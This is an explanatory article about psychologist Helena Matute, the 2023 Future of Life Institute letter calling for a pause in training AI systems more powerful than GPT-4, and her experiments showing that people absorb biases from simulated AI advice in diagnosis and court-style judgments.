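# Helena Matute and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training

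## What did the pause letter ask for, and why did Helena Matute support it?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that works on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons and biotechnology, wrote "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" and began gathering signatures. FLI and the signatories wanted AI companies and laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. By September more than 30,000 people had signed, according to FLI's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). They included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and people from outside the field, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

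Helena Matute is professor of experimental psychology at the University of Deusto in Bilbao, where she directs the Experimental Psychology Laboratory. She mainly studies cognitive illusions, the mistakes that healthy people make in predictable ways. Most of this work is on the illusion of causality, in which people see a causal link between unrelated events. For example, a patient may take a useless remedy, recover from an illness that would have passed anyway, and credit the remedy. Her publication list at Deusto includes studies of gamblers, pseudoscience and belief in the paranormal. From 2021 it also includes experiments on AI, including one on how algorithms influence political and dating decisions. According to a biographical note in the Universidad Complutense de Madrid's *Influencia de la IA en las decisiones humanas* (2024), she has published more than 100 journal articles and six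 books and is a past president of the Spanish Society for Experimental Psychology. She also belongs to Jakiunde, the Basque academy of sciences, arts and letters. Her interest in AI predates the letter, and in November 2022 she spoke about the subject in *The biases of artificial intelligence*, a talk for the CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona.

### The terms of the letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not bring this about quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

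Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model's abilities by running huge quantities of data through it on specialised computers. The pause would have applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4 on sale, other firms could have built products on it, and research on smaller systems could have carried on. The institute said it was not proposing a pause on AI development in general, only a step back from a race towards ever larger models whose behaviour nobody can predict. The letter's conditions about verification and coverage address the same race, because a laboratory that stops alone loses ground to one that carries on. Each therefore has a reason to stop only if it can see that the others have stopped too.

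The letter does not define "more powerful", either by an amount of computing or by a test score, so a laboratory preparing a new model would have had to judge for itself whether the model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

The signatories called for a pause because they believed AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that such systems could profoundly change life on Earth. They argued that a change on that scale required planning to match, which was not happening because laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once there was good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, with stronger confidence required when the possible effects were greater. OpenAI had written that at some point it might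 be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models. The signatories agreed and said that point had arrived.

Between the letter's premises and its request, the Future of Life Institute asked readers four questions. It asked whether people should let machines fill information channels with propaganda and falsehood, whether they should automate every job, including the fulfilling ones, whether they should build nonhuman minds that could one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The institute did not answer these questions, but it insisted that unelected technology leaders must not decide them.

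Of these worries, propaganda and unemployment require only technology that companies were already selling in 2023, while the replacement of humanity by other minds depends on systems that did not exist. The letter's references are similarly mixed. They include *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models, and *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that far exceed human intelligence. A reader who was persuaded by only one of these kinds of concern could still sign the letter.

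Laboratories and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. A system that met the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute took this standard from the criminal courts, and it was far stricter than anything then in force for software. Researchers were to turn from building larger models to making the existing ones more accurate, more transparent and easier to interpret.

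Alongside the pause, the letter asked AI developers to work with policymakers on new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of the most capable systems and the large pools of computing power behind them, and watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic. It also called for auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, public funding for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". Few legislatures could do all this in six months, and the letter set no deadline for it. On 12 April, the institute followed up with policy recommendations in a separate paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

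The institute argued that societies could hold back on AI development as they had on human cloning, changes to the human germline (the genes that pass to descendants), eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe new abilities in order to study it.

### The evidence for Matute's signature

In the known interviews, articles and press reports in Spanish, English and Basque, Matute does not discuss the letter and no reporter names her as a signatory. Her signature is therefore unconfirmed, and there is no known statement of her reasons for signing. If her name is on the institute's list, that entry is the only known evidence that she signed.

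An entry for Matute in the pause letter's list of signatories would make it likely that she signed, and an entry labelled "verified" would make it nearly certain. The Future of Life Institute describes its checks on the signatories' page of an earlier appeal, the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016). Every published signature goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. For signatures labelled "verified", either the institute has also been in direct contact with the signer, or the signer has declared the signature on a publicly accessible web page. Mistakes are still possible, and the pause letter's own page gives a contact address for people who find that their signature has been "added in error".

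Counts of the signatures disagree. *Why They're Worried*, by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports more than 50,000 within two months of the letter's publication (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), while the letter's page now shows 31,810. The larger figure may have included names that the vetting later removed, though neither the students nor the Future of Life Institute gives that explanation.

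Matute's absence from the press coverage is weak evidence that she didn't sign the letter. When the six months ended, the institute published statements by eight prominent signatories. Matute was not among them, but the institute also left out some 30,000 people who had signed. The abstract of her 2024 lecture in Madrid on AI and human decisions, published in the Universidad Complutense de Madrid announcement, doesn't mention the letter either, but a lecturer has no particular reason to list old signatures in an abstract.

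Matute's views on the letter can't safely be inferred from her research. As a psychologist who studies how people come to believe false things, she has an obvious interest in the letter's question about propaganda and untruth, but interviews with confirmed signatories show that this kind of inference is unreliable.

### Reasons that other signatories gave

Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories in the spring of 2023 to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had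 not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, of the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average it matched what he believed.

The letter's supporters wanted to draw attention to AI's risks. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alan Winfield signed to draw attention to the risks, but expected regulators, rather than a thousand signatures, to make the difference. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in statements collected by the Future of Life Institute that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people would respond.

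The sample is small and includes only people who chose to reply. They came from the first few hundred signatories, many of whom the institute had approached personally before publication, and people who found the letter online later may have taken it more literally. Still, everyone who answered thought that AI was developing too fast for its own good. That is probably the most anyone can infer from a signature alone, including Matute's if she gave one.

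Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, is one of the researchers whose work on neural networks made current AI possible. He signed the letter on 29 March 2023, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the research institute he founded. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained at length that he wanted to alert the public to an acceleration he had not foreseen, and that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. The difference was that machines could now hold a conversation and pass for human, which is roughly the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed for machine intelligence in 1950.

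Bengio mainly feared what people would do with that ability. Someone could use it to manipulate public opinion, and any person, company or country that owned the strongest tools would gain power at the expense of democracy and working markets. He thought commercial competition made this worse. Less cautious firms had held the advantage since ChatGPT's release, and he worried that companies would abandon the habits of openness that AI research had developed over the previous decade. He suspected that many people inside those firms hoped for regulation that would bind their rivals as well.

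He had some reservations about the letter's more dramatic passages. He wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He accepted that someone might in future build autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals, and he wanted researchers to study that risk, but he wanted it weighed by its probability against the more tangible harm to people alive today. He saw little chance that the companies would slow down, but he signed anyway, comparing the effort to work on climate change, where each step can reduce future damage even if the larger campaign is failing.

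Carles Sierra, who directs the AI research institute of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), focused on product safety in remarks to the Spanish news agency EFE in April 2023, published by the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio de Antofagasta. He described a growing concern about a kind of arms race between technology companies, which had invested a great deal of money, wanted to earn it back, and were competing for the largest share of the market without much prudence. He rejected the charge of catastrophism. He objected that nobody had evaluated the systems, and compared them with medicines, which regulators approve only after years of work and three phases of clinical trials. AI companies, he said, were releasing a new version about once a month to everybody at once. He also pointed out that these systems are designed to produce answers that are plausible and sound human, but may not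 be true.

The comparison with medicines only partly fits the letter. Drug regulators control what reaches patients, and Sierra objected to how companies released their models to the public, but the pause applied to training. A company could have observed it in full and still released an untested model as powerful as GPT-4 to millions of people. The audited protocols that the institute wanted at the end of the six months come closer to what Sierra was describing. He also told EFE that he opposed prohibition and favoured regulation, and he hoped for a worldwide code of ethics, which he was discussing with Stuart Russell.

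The same newspaper report includes another Spanish signatory, Pablo Jarillo-Herrero of MIT, whose chief worry was disinformation. He thought a pause, if it happened, might help governments understand the dangers and regulate. But he was pessimistic about humanity's record of containing unwanted technologies. He thought AI would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because a bomb requires rare materials and complex equipment, while anyone with a few computers can use AI. Bengio, by contrast, had argued that since the world managed to regulate nuclear weapons after 1945, it could reach a similar agreement on AI.

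## What risks does Matute see in AI, and what do the experiments show?

Matute has discussed the risks of AI in an essay, lectures and an interview. Her main worry is that people trust AI systems too much and let them shape their decisions. She has also run experiments to test whether this happens, most of them published after the letter.

### Matute's public statements

Matute's fullest account is in *Artificial intelligence at stake* (Azkune Galparsoro and Matute Greño), published by the Basque science magazine Elhuyar. In it, she and Gorka Azkune, a computer scientist at the University of the Basque Country, each answer the same three questions. The piece is undated but probably predates ChatGPT, since Azkune writes that a chess program cannot drive a car or solve a sudoku, and Matute's examples of AI include the board game Go and self-driving cars.

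Azkune thought the law should regulate what people use AI for, rather than the technology itself. He thought machines were a very long way from deciding to do harm by themselves. He worried more that systems trained on human data would reproduce and spread human prejudices.

In her half of the article, Matute called AI a very powerful technology that could help humanity progress but could also create great risks. She wrote that AI systems still made many mistakes and that people relied on them too readily, for example when a system advised against hiring someone or releasing a prisoner. She warned that these systems often have goals that are hard to see and differ from those of the people they affect. A company may set a system to maximise profit, and the system may then refuse mortgages to the poorest applicants without explanation, or keep children watching ever more extreme videos. She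 accepted that the conscious machines of science fiction were a long way off, but objected to using this as an excuse not to worry, because a machine can do damage without being aware of it.

She also wanted society to have suitable control systems, cybersecurity and what the English version calls "adequate extinction mechanisms" (probably a mistranslation of ways to switch a system off) before it moved ahead in the riskier areas of AI. She asked who should be liable for harm, and whether society could accept constant surveillance, facial recognition in schools and autonomous weapons. This is the closest she comes to the pause letter, whose signatories also wanted safeguards in place before more powerful systems were developed. But she did not propose that anyone stop training AI, and she did not predict that machines would take control of civilisation or replace humanity.

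In an undated lecture to doctoral students in Burgos, Matute said the robots of films were "very, very far away", according to the Universidad de Burgos. She talked instead about systems that already record what people do and use the data to predict their behaviour. She praised AI's effectiveness in medical diagnosis and described robots that remind older people to take their medication. But she expected the technology to change the job market, and remarked that "we have not yet decided what we are going to do with the humans". She was talking about employment, not the letter's question about nonhuman minds replacing people.

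Matute was already researching bias before the letter. Her publications on science.eus, a Basque research portal, include a 2021 paper on possible gender bias in automated job alerts and a 2022 paper on human cognitive biases in AI. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, an interview that followed her October 2023 paper on the subject, she described a loop in which AI systems learn biases from human data, people pick up biases from AI, and those people then create more biased systems. "I'm very worried," she said, and she thought the loop would be very hard to escape. She also thought everyone needed to know much more about how AI systems work, and complained that developers disclose too little about how they build and train them.

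She says several times that testing an AI system's technical performance is not enough. In the abstract of her September 2024 lecture at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid, she argues that people must also test how AI interacts with its users and influences them. A software audit can measure how often a medical system gives the wrong diagnosis, for example, but not whether doctors notice the mistakes or go on to make the same mistakes themselves.

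### Inherited bias

Matute and Lucía Vicente, then a psychologist at Deusto, looked for this last effect in three experiments. They reported the results on 3 October 2023, so their paper can't have been a reason for anyone to sign the pause letter in March. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) defines bias as a systematic error, as opposed to an occasional or random one. For example, an AI system is biased if it always gets the same kind of case wrong, but unreliable if it gets one diagnosis in ten wrong at random.

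Participants had to diagnose an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome, from images of invented tissue samples. Each image was a square of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow "cells". Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells was positive, and the other half learned the opposite rule. The samples ranged from 80% dark and 20% light cells to 20% dark and 80% light. Before starting, everyone had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly.

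The researchers simulated the AI by putting a label reading "positive" or "negative" above each image and telling participants that it came from a diagnostic system. In the first two experiments, 50 of the 60 labels were correct. The other ten, all on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, were wrong. The researchers kept these samples out of the first ten images so that participants would have time to develop some trust in the system.

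A participant in the second experiment learns that a sample with more dark cells than light ones is positive. She might first see a mostly light sample that the AI has labelled "negative", and agree. After more correct labels like this, the AI labels a sample "positive" although it is 40% dark and 60% light. She can see that the label is wrong if she looks carefully, but she may accept it. After 60 samples the labels disappear, and she classifies 25 more on her own. If she still calls the 40/60 samples positive, she has inherited the AI's bias. Five of the new samples are half dark and half light, so the rule doesn't classify them. The researchers can use these to see whether she extends the AI's error to cases it never labelled.

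In each of the first two experiments, a control group classified the same samples without labels. In the third, all participants worked both with and without the AI, but the order differed between groups. The table shows the share of 40/60 samples that each group in Vicente and Matute's experiments got wrong.

| Experiment and group | People | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: with AI | 85 | 19% | – |
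| 1: without AI | 84 | 6% | – |
| 2: with AI, then without | 100 | 35% | 18% |
| 2: without AI throughout | 99 | 6% | 5% |
| 3: with AI, then without | 98 | 37% | 33% |
| 3: without AI, then with | 99 | 7% | 37% |

The participants in Experiment 1 were psychology students, and those in the other experiments were adults recruited online through Prolific. The paper's text gives slightly higher averages for Experiment 1, 2.21 and 0.69 errors in ten. All the groups made almost no mistakes on the other kinds of sample, so the wrong labels are the obvious explanation for the difference.

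The second experiment is the cleanest test of whether people inherit the AI's bias, because its control group never saw the AI. When the labels disappeared, the assisted group's errors fell by about half but were still more than three times as common as the control group's. The assisted group also classified an average of 2.91 of the five ambiguous samples in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.15 in the control group. This difference is small, and the assisted group's average was not far above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

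In the third experiment, the group that began with the AI made nearly as many errors after the researchers switched it off. Among people who first practised alone, the error rate rose from 7% to 37% as soon as the wrong labels appeared, although Vicente and Matute had expected them to resist the labels.

In the second experiment, 58% of the assisted group reported noticing errors by the AI, as did about 81% of all participants in the third. In the first two experiments, people who made more errors also rated the AI as more accurate and trusted medical AI more. But they answered these questions after the task, and a person who had accepted every label had little reason to rate the AI badly. In the third experiment, people's errors were not related to these ratings, so trust can't fully explain the errors.

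Vicente and Matute offer two possible explanations for the errors that remained. Participants may have stopped examining the samples closely and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the labels. The ambiguous samples and the persistence of errors in the third experiment support the second explanation, which Vicente and Matute lean towards. Participants who learned a new rule may even have thought it sensible, since the labels came from a system presented as a medical aid and seemed to reflect information about borderline samples that the instructions had left out.

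The paper also describes the influence as long-term, but the experiments cannot establish that. The unaided phase came immediately after the assisted one, and when the researchers later used the same procedure, the whole session took about 14 minutes. They did not retest participants the next day or after months of working with a real system.

The experiments also test only half of Matute's loop. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Deusto University's press release about the paper, warns that people and AI may become trapped in a "dangerous loop". Vicente and Matute showed that people could copy a system's error, but they did not train another system on those people's decisions to see whether the error came back or grew.

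Doctors who commented on the research for Scientific American doubted that it had much relevance to medicine. Joseph Kvedar, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, pointed out that the participants were not medical professionals and the software was not an approved product. He thought the experiments had very limited implications for physicians, though he called their psychological design "almost flawless". Keith Dreyer, of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, said the premise did not match medical imaging. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, considered it novel that the bias persisted after the advice stopped.

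An expert such as a radiologist might do better than these participants, because years of knowledge could help them spot a wrong label. But expertise doesn't always protect people while they are receiving advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Adam and colleagues in which biased recommendations on how to respond to mental health emergencies strongly influenced experts as well as non-experts. Neither experiment shows whether experts would keep the bias afterwards.

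Vicente and Matute also did not include a group that received the same wrong labels from a person. People learn biases from each other too, so the effect may not be specific to AI. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Scientific American reasons AI could be worse. People may consider it more objective than a human adviser, and it presents right and wrong answers with the same apparent confidence, without the pauses and gestures that show a person is unsure.

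### Human supervision of AI

Governments often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews an AI system's advice or makes the final decision. Matute and three colleagues tested this safeguard in two simulated court experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). They modelled the experiments on RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's assessment first and then confirm or change it. The researchers wanted to know whether people would decide better if they had to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

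In the first experiment, 150 Spanish adults read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and judged the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. An invented AI also rated the probability as high or low. Its ratings matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it before giving a judgment, while the other group gave a judgment before seeing the rating.

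In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first gave the answer that matched the witnesses, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted that rating outright. By elimination, another 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other wrong answer, with the AI's rating in front of them. They had noticed that something was wrong with the rating, but it still moved them away from the evidence.

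Judging first did not protect people for long. When the group that judged first saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34.2% in the other group. The AI helped in the two cases where it was correct. Of those who saw its rating first, 63.2% got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first.

The second experiment used nine cases, clearer evidence and 260 Spanish speakers from several countries. The AI was wrong in three cases, and participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI pointed to guilt, people who judged first gave an average score of 18.1, and people who had seen the AI's rating gave 28.2. When the witnesses pointed to guilt but the AI pointed to innocence, the scores were 79.8 and 70.8. The wrong advice shifted the average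 scores by about ten points, so on average people still sided with the witnesses. This time the AI's correct advice made no significant difference. Once the wrong ratings were on screen, only about 30% of each group gave the right answer in all three of the affected cases.

These results illustrate Matute's point about testing. In both experiments the AI was right two times out of three in every group, so a purely technical audit would have given it the same score each time. But people's decisions changed depending on when they saw its rating. Agudo and colleagues want audits to cover details such as this timing and whether the people using a system know its error rate. They suggest that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee settle any disagreement.

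The participants were lay people with nothing at stake. The researchers cite earlier work in which lay people and professionals behaved alike when using such systems. But officials seem to accept far more advice than these participants did. The paper reports that RisCanvi's users disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten prisoners it classifies as high risk reoffend. An official may fear blame for overruling the system or have too little time to question it. But the 3.2% covers all assessments, including the correct ones, so it doesn't show how often officials accept a mistake.

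In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), another group of researchers found a related weakness in supervision. People checked an algorithm's predictions of other people's performance, and they adjusted predictions with large errors slightly less often than those with smaller errors (60% versus 64%), although supervision should be most useful when a system is badly wrong.

### Later studies and warnings

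In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (2025), Vicente, Matute and two colleagues based in Italy repeated the diagnosis task in a study framed as medical training. The assisted group again made more errors on the cases where the AI had been wrong, both while using the AI and afterwards. The researchers concluded that teachers should introduce AI carefully, because a student who learns from a biased system may repeat its errors in later work.

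In April 2026, Vicente and Matute reported three more experiments, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, that tested whether a warning could prevent people from inheriting an AI's bias. In the first, with 175 students, they told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, which means the same thing, and gave a third no figure. With the AI's help, the groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29% of the affected samples, respectively. After the AI was off, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, but these later differences were not statistically significant.

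A general message that AI can be biased and make mistakes worked better in the second experiment, with 198 adults. While the AI was on, people who read the message misclassified about 17% of the affected samples, compared with about 30% for people who did not read it. Afterwards, the rates were about 14% and 28%.

The third experiment, with 243 adults, added a group that received the warning but never saw the AI's recommendations. This time the warning hardly helped while people were using the AI. The warned group got 32% of the affected samples wrong and the unwarned group 35%, while people working alone got 4% wrong. In the unaided phase, the rates were 15%, 24% and 6%, respectively. The unwarned group still did significantly worse in that phase than the people who had always worked alone, which replicates the inherited bias.

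Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning reduced inheritance, because the warned group did not differ significantly from the people who had worked alone. But it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the warning works. They acknowledge that stronger measures may be necessary, and that too much warning could make people distrust a system that performs better than they do.

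They also defend their use of an easy task, arguing that organisations sometimes introduce AI to save time or money in work that people already do well, where a biased system can make the results worse. The argument is reasonable, but an easy task leaves out cases where a person has no good way to check the answer. A coloured label is also much simpler than the advice of a chatbot, which can explain its reasoning and respond to objections. Explanations could make an error more persuasive or easier to spot, and Matute's experiments don't show which.

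Other researchers have found similar effects with different tasks. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), biased recommendations moved people's decisions towards or away from gender stereotypes, depending on the direction of the bias, and the effect appeared again in a larger repeat of the experiment. Those results concern decisions made while receiving advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) comes closer to Matute's claim, because it found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI became more biased themselves. One of the systems used was a popular image generator rather than a simulation.

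## How do the objections to a pause bear on Matute's position, and what happened afterwards?

The best evidence that Matute signed the pause letter is a copy of its early list of signatories, posted on a blog in March. Entry 357 in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) reads "Helena Matute, Deusto University, Spain, Professor of Psychology". The copy looks faithful, since it also includes Moshe Vardi, Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Benjamin Rosman, who all told Struckman and Kupiec why they had signed. But it doesn't mark any signature as verified, and it repeats several names, perhaps because the institute had not finished cleaning the list.

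False signatures were a problem in the first days. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, the Future of Life Institute explained that the letter had reached social media too early and that people had maliciously added names to it. The institute had since improved its checks and said that everyone at the top of the list was genuine, but it did not specify how many names that covered. Matute probably did sign, since a hoaxer would probably have chosen somebody more famous than a psychologist in Bilbao.

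Matute almost certainly did not help write the letter. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and the other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Matute is not known to have replied to the letter's critics. The institute answered common objections in its FAQ, but said that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

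### Present harms

Nuria Oliver, scientific director of the research institute ELLIS Alicante, criticised the letter in the El País newspaper article *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (3 May 2023). She argued that it focused on "existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival) and overlooked the damage AI was already doing. She said companies were using huge amounts of data without explicit consent, and workers in developing countries were labelling data and correcting AI systems for meagre wages. Algorithms were also making discrimination worse and manipulating people without their noticing. Her other objections included secrecy, carbon emissions, invented facts, and the power that a few companies and their owners had gained.

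Oliver blamed this emphasis on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to people who might live in the far future. In her description, longtermists imagine progress as trillions of digital "post-humans" living in a simulation, and space colonies built with the help of a friendly, all-powerful AI. She thought this vision could justify neglecting poverty and inequality today, as long as these problems did not threaten that future.

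The letter does not mention space colonies or simulated people, but Oliver exaggerated when she wrote that present harms were absent from it. Its signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs, objected to the power of unelected technology leaders, and called for more accurate and transparent systems. They did not mention privacy, data workers, carbon emissions, discrimination, or bias, the subject of most of Matute's research on AI.

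Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that four researchers whose work the letter cites had also expressed concern. One prominent critic was Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a co-author of the first paper in the letter's references. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, she agreed that laboratories were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone was building a "digital mind". Her paper had warned about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the natural world and the supply of information, none of which requires AI to be "too powerful". Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, told the magazine that longtermists had helped create the race. Torres said they had promoted human-level AI as humanity's saviour, billionaires had believed them and companies had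 started building it, and the longtermists had then panicked at the speed of progress.

Two academics made similar points in Terrasa's *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023), a report in the newspaper El Mundo on 4 April. Óscar Cordón, professor of AI at the University of Granada, compared worrying about superintelligence with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, did not believe that AI would become superintelligent, and said that people needed to look at present risks rather than science fiction.

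The Future of Life Institute replied in the FAQ that AI systems of any ability can cause harm, and named discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on workers, weapons and environmental damage. It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and other measures against these harms, and said that people could work on present and future dangers at the same time. This defends the institute reasonably well, but the letter less well, because the letter had left out some of these harms.

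Present and future harms were also harder to separate than either side suggested. As an example of the immediate risks that deserved attention, Coeckelbergh mentioned a Belgian who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The institute used what appears to be the same case to show why even people who dismissed human-level AI as hype should worry about increasingly powerful systems.

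Matute's published concerns are mostly on the critics' side. Like Oliver, she has written about discrimination, surveillance, secrecy and systems that steer people towards a company's goals. Her research comes closest to a remark by José Ignacio Latorre, who wrote a book on ethics for machines and opposed the pause. He told Terrasa that the deepest ethical problem was the "delegation of decisions". He thought having such powerful tools available influences people's choices, weakens their reasoning and encourages them to give up decisions systematically. Agudo, Matute and their colleagues later found something similar on a small scale, when a simulated AI's wrong ratings drew people away from the witnesses' evidence.

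But several people with these worries still supported the letter. Pablo Jarillo-Herrero told El Mercurio de Antofagasta that AI is trained on material containing the same biases as people, so its answers are full of false stereotypes. Ulises Cortés, an AI researcher at Barcelona's supercomputing centre who also signed, feared that a rapid decline in the quality of truth would destroy critical thinking and do enormous damage to democracy.

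A more serious objection is that the pause might not have prevented harms like those Matute studies. The risk tool in Catalan prisons and the imaginary diagnostic aid in her experiments are both far simpler than GPT-4, so companies and governments could have kept using such systems throughout the six months. The letter's requests for audits and certification would have been more useful, provided that auditors also tested how the systems affect their users.

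### Enforcement

Coeckelbergh also doubted that a moratorium would work, because people would find ways around it. Guillermo Simari, an AI professor in Argentina, told Terrasa that it is very difficult to be ethical when others are not. He was talking about regulation in general, but a pause faces the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone, criticised the letter in Time, writing that a pause was not enough and that developers needed to "shut it all down".

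Oliver pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4 that nobody outside the company could tell what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

The Future of Life Institute suggested measuring a model's power by the total computation used to train it, which it said most researchers considered a good proxy. A pause could then apply to any training run above a fixed threshold. This answers part of Oliver's objection, because regulators could set the threshold without knowing everything about GPT-4. But better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same computation, and somebody would still have to check what each laboratory was running. The signatories wanted governments to track large pools of computing power, but they asked for this alongside the pause, so the tracking would not have been ready when the pause began.

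The institute thought the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with their rivals, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by developing a system they may be unable to control. The claim about six months is hard to reconcile with the letter's description of AI development as an out-of-control race. If new models were arriving that quickly, a six-month delay could matter a great deal to a company near the front.

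The institute cited the Asilomar conference of 1975 as a precedent. Scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because they feared it might be dangerous. At the conference, researchers and government experts banned some experiments and set rules for doing others safely, and the institute credited this with helping biotechnology to flourish. Asilomar shows that researchers can agree to stop for a while, but in 2023 the laboratories were competing for customers and investors as well as discoveries. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, Terrasa reports, and the bank UBS expected the market for AI services to reach $90 billion by 2025.

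Competition also made critics suspicious of the signatories' motives. Cordón wondered whether some of the companies behind the letter were losing the research race, and Coeckelbergh called the signatories "part of the problem". By the end of March, the Future of Life Institute had counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among them. Some of the executives could have gained from a delay to OpenAI, but Matute, a professor of experimental psychology, had no obvious commercial reason to want one.

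Matute has not publicly explained how anyone could enforce a pause. She complained in Scientific American that developers disclose too little about how they build and train their systems, which helps explain why a pause would be hard to enforce.

### Regulation and education

Latorre shared much of the signatories' alarm. He thought a powerful technology was reaching a society that lacked the education for it and whose legal system was not ready. But he told Terrasa that the solution was to speed up lawmaking and keep AI under ethical supervision, rather than stop scientific development. Coeckelbergh wanted independent audits, solid regulation and more money for independent research on AI's ethical and political effects. He also wanted safeguards against governments using AI to oppress people, which a pause among private laboratories would do little to prevent.

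Oliver thought nobody could develop a system of governance in six months, when Europe had already spent more than two years working on its AI Act. She wanted societies to regulate AI intelligently, stop abusive practices, and educate people to make them harder to manipulate. She was right about the timetable, because the EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024, more than a year after the letter.

The Future of Life Institute conceded that its proposed reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the pause would give the laboratories time to coordinate and help create the political will for regulation. It also said UNESCO had already used the letter to urge governments to move faster on AI ethics. This reasoning makes the pause more plausible as a first step, but the laboratories could still have resumed training long before the new rules were ready.

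In the World Economic Forum's video interview *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Stuart Russell complained that critics had misunderstood the letter and that some took it for a call to ban AI research. Ricard Martínez, a Spanish commentator, also took a more moderate view in *Could We Stop Breaking Things With AI?* (2023), treating the proposal as a response to the need to manage risk.

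Other signatories in Spain supported regulation as strongly as the critics did. Cortés asked Terrasa's readers to imagine that somebody had left a thousand uncertified cars in Madrid for anyone to drive without a licence, including children. He said this was what was happening on the internet. Cristina Urdiales, a robotics researcher at the University of Málaga, wanted tools to make each new system transparent and explicable, or at least a seal of certification. She complained that bananas from the Canary Islands had a seal while AI systems that could be much more dangerous did not. El Mundo doesn't identify Urdiales as a signatory, but she is entry 184 in Career Settler's copy of the list.

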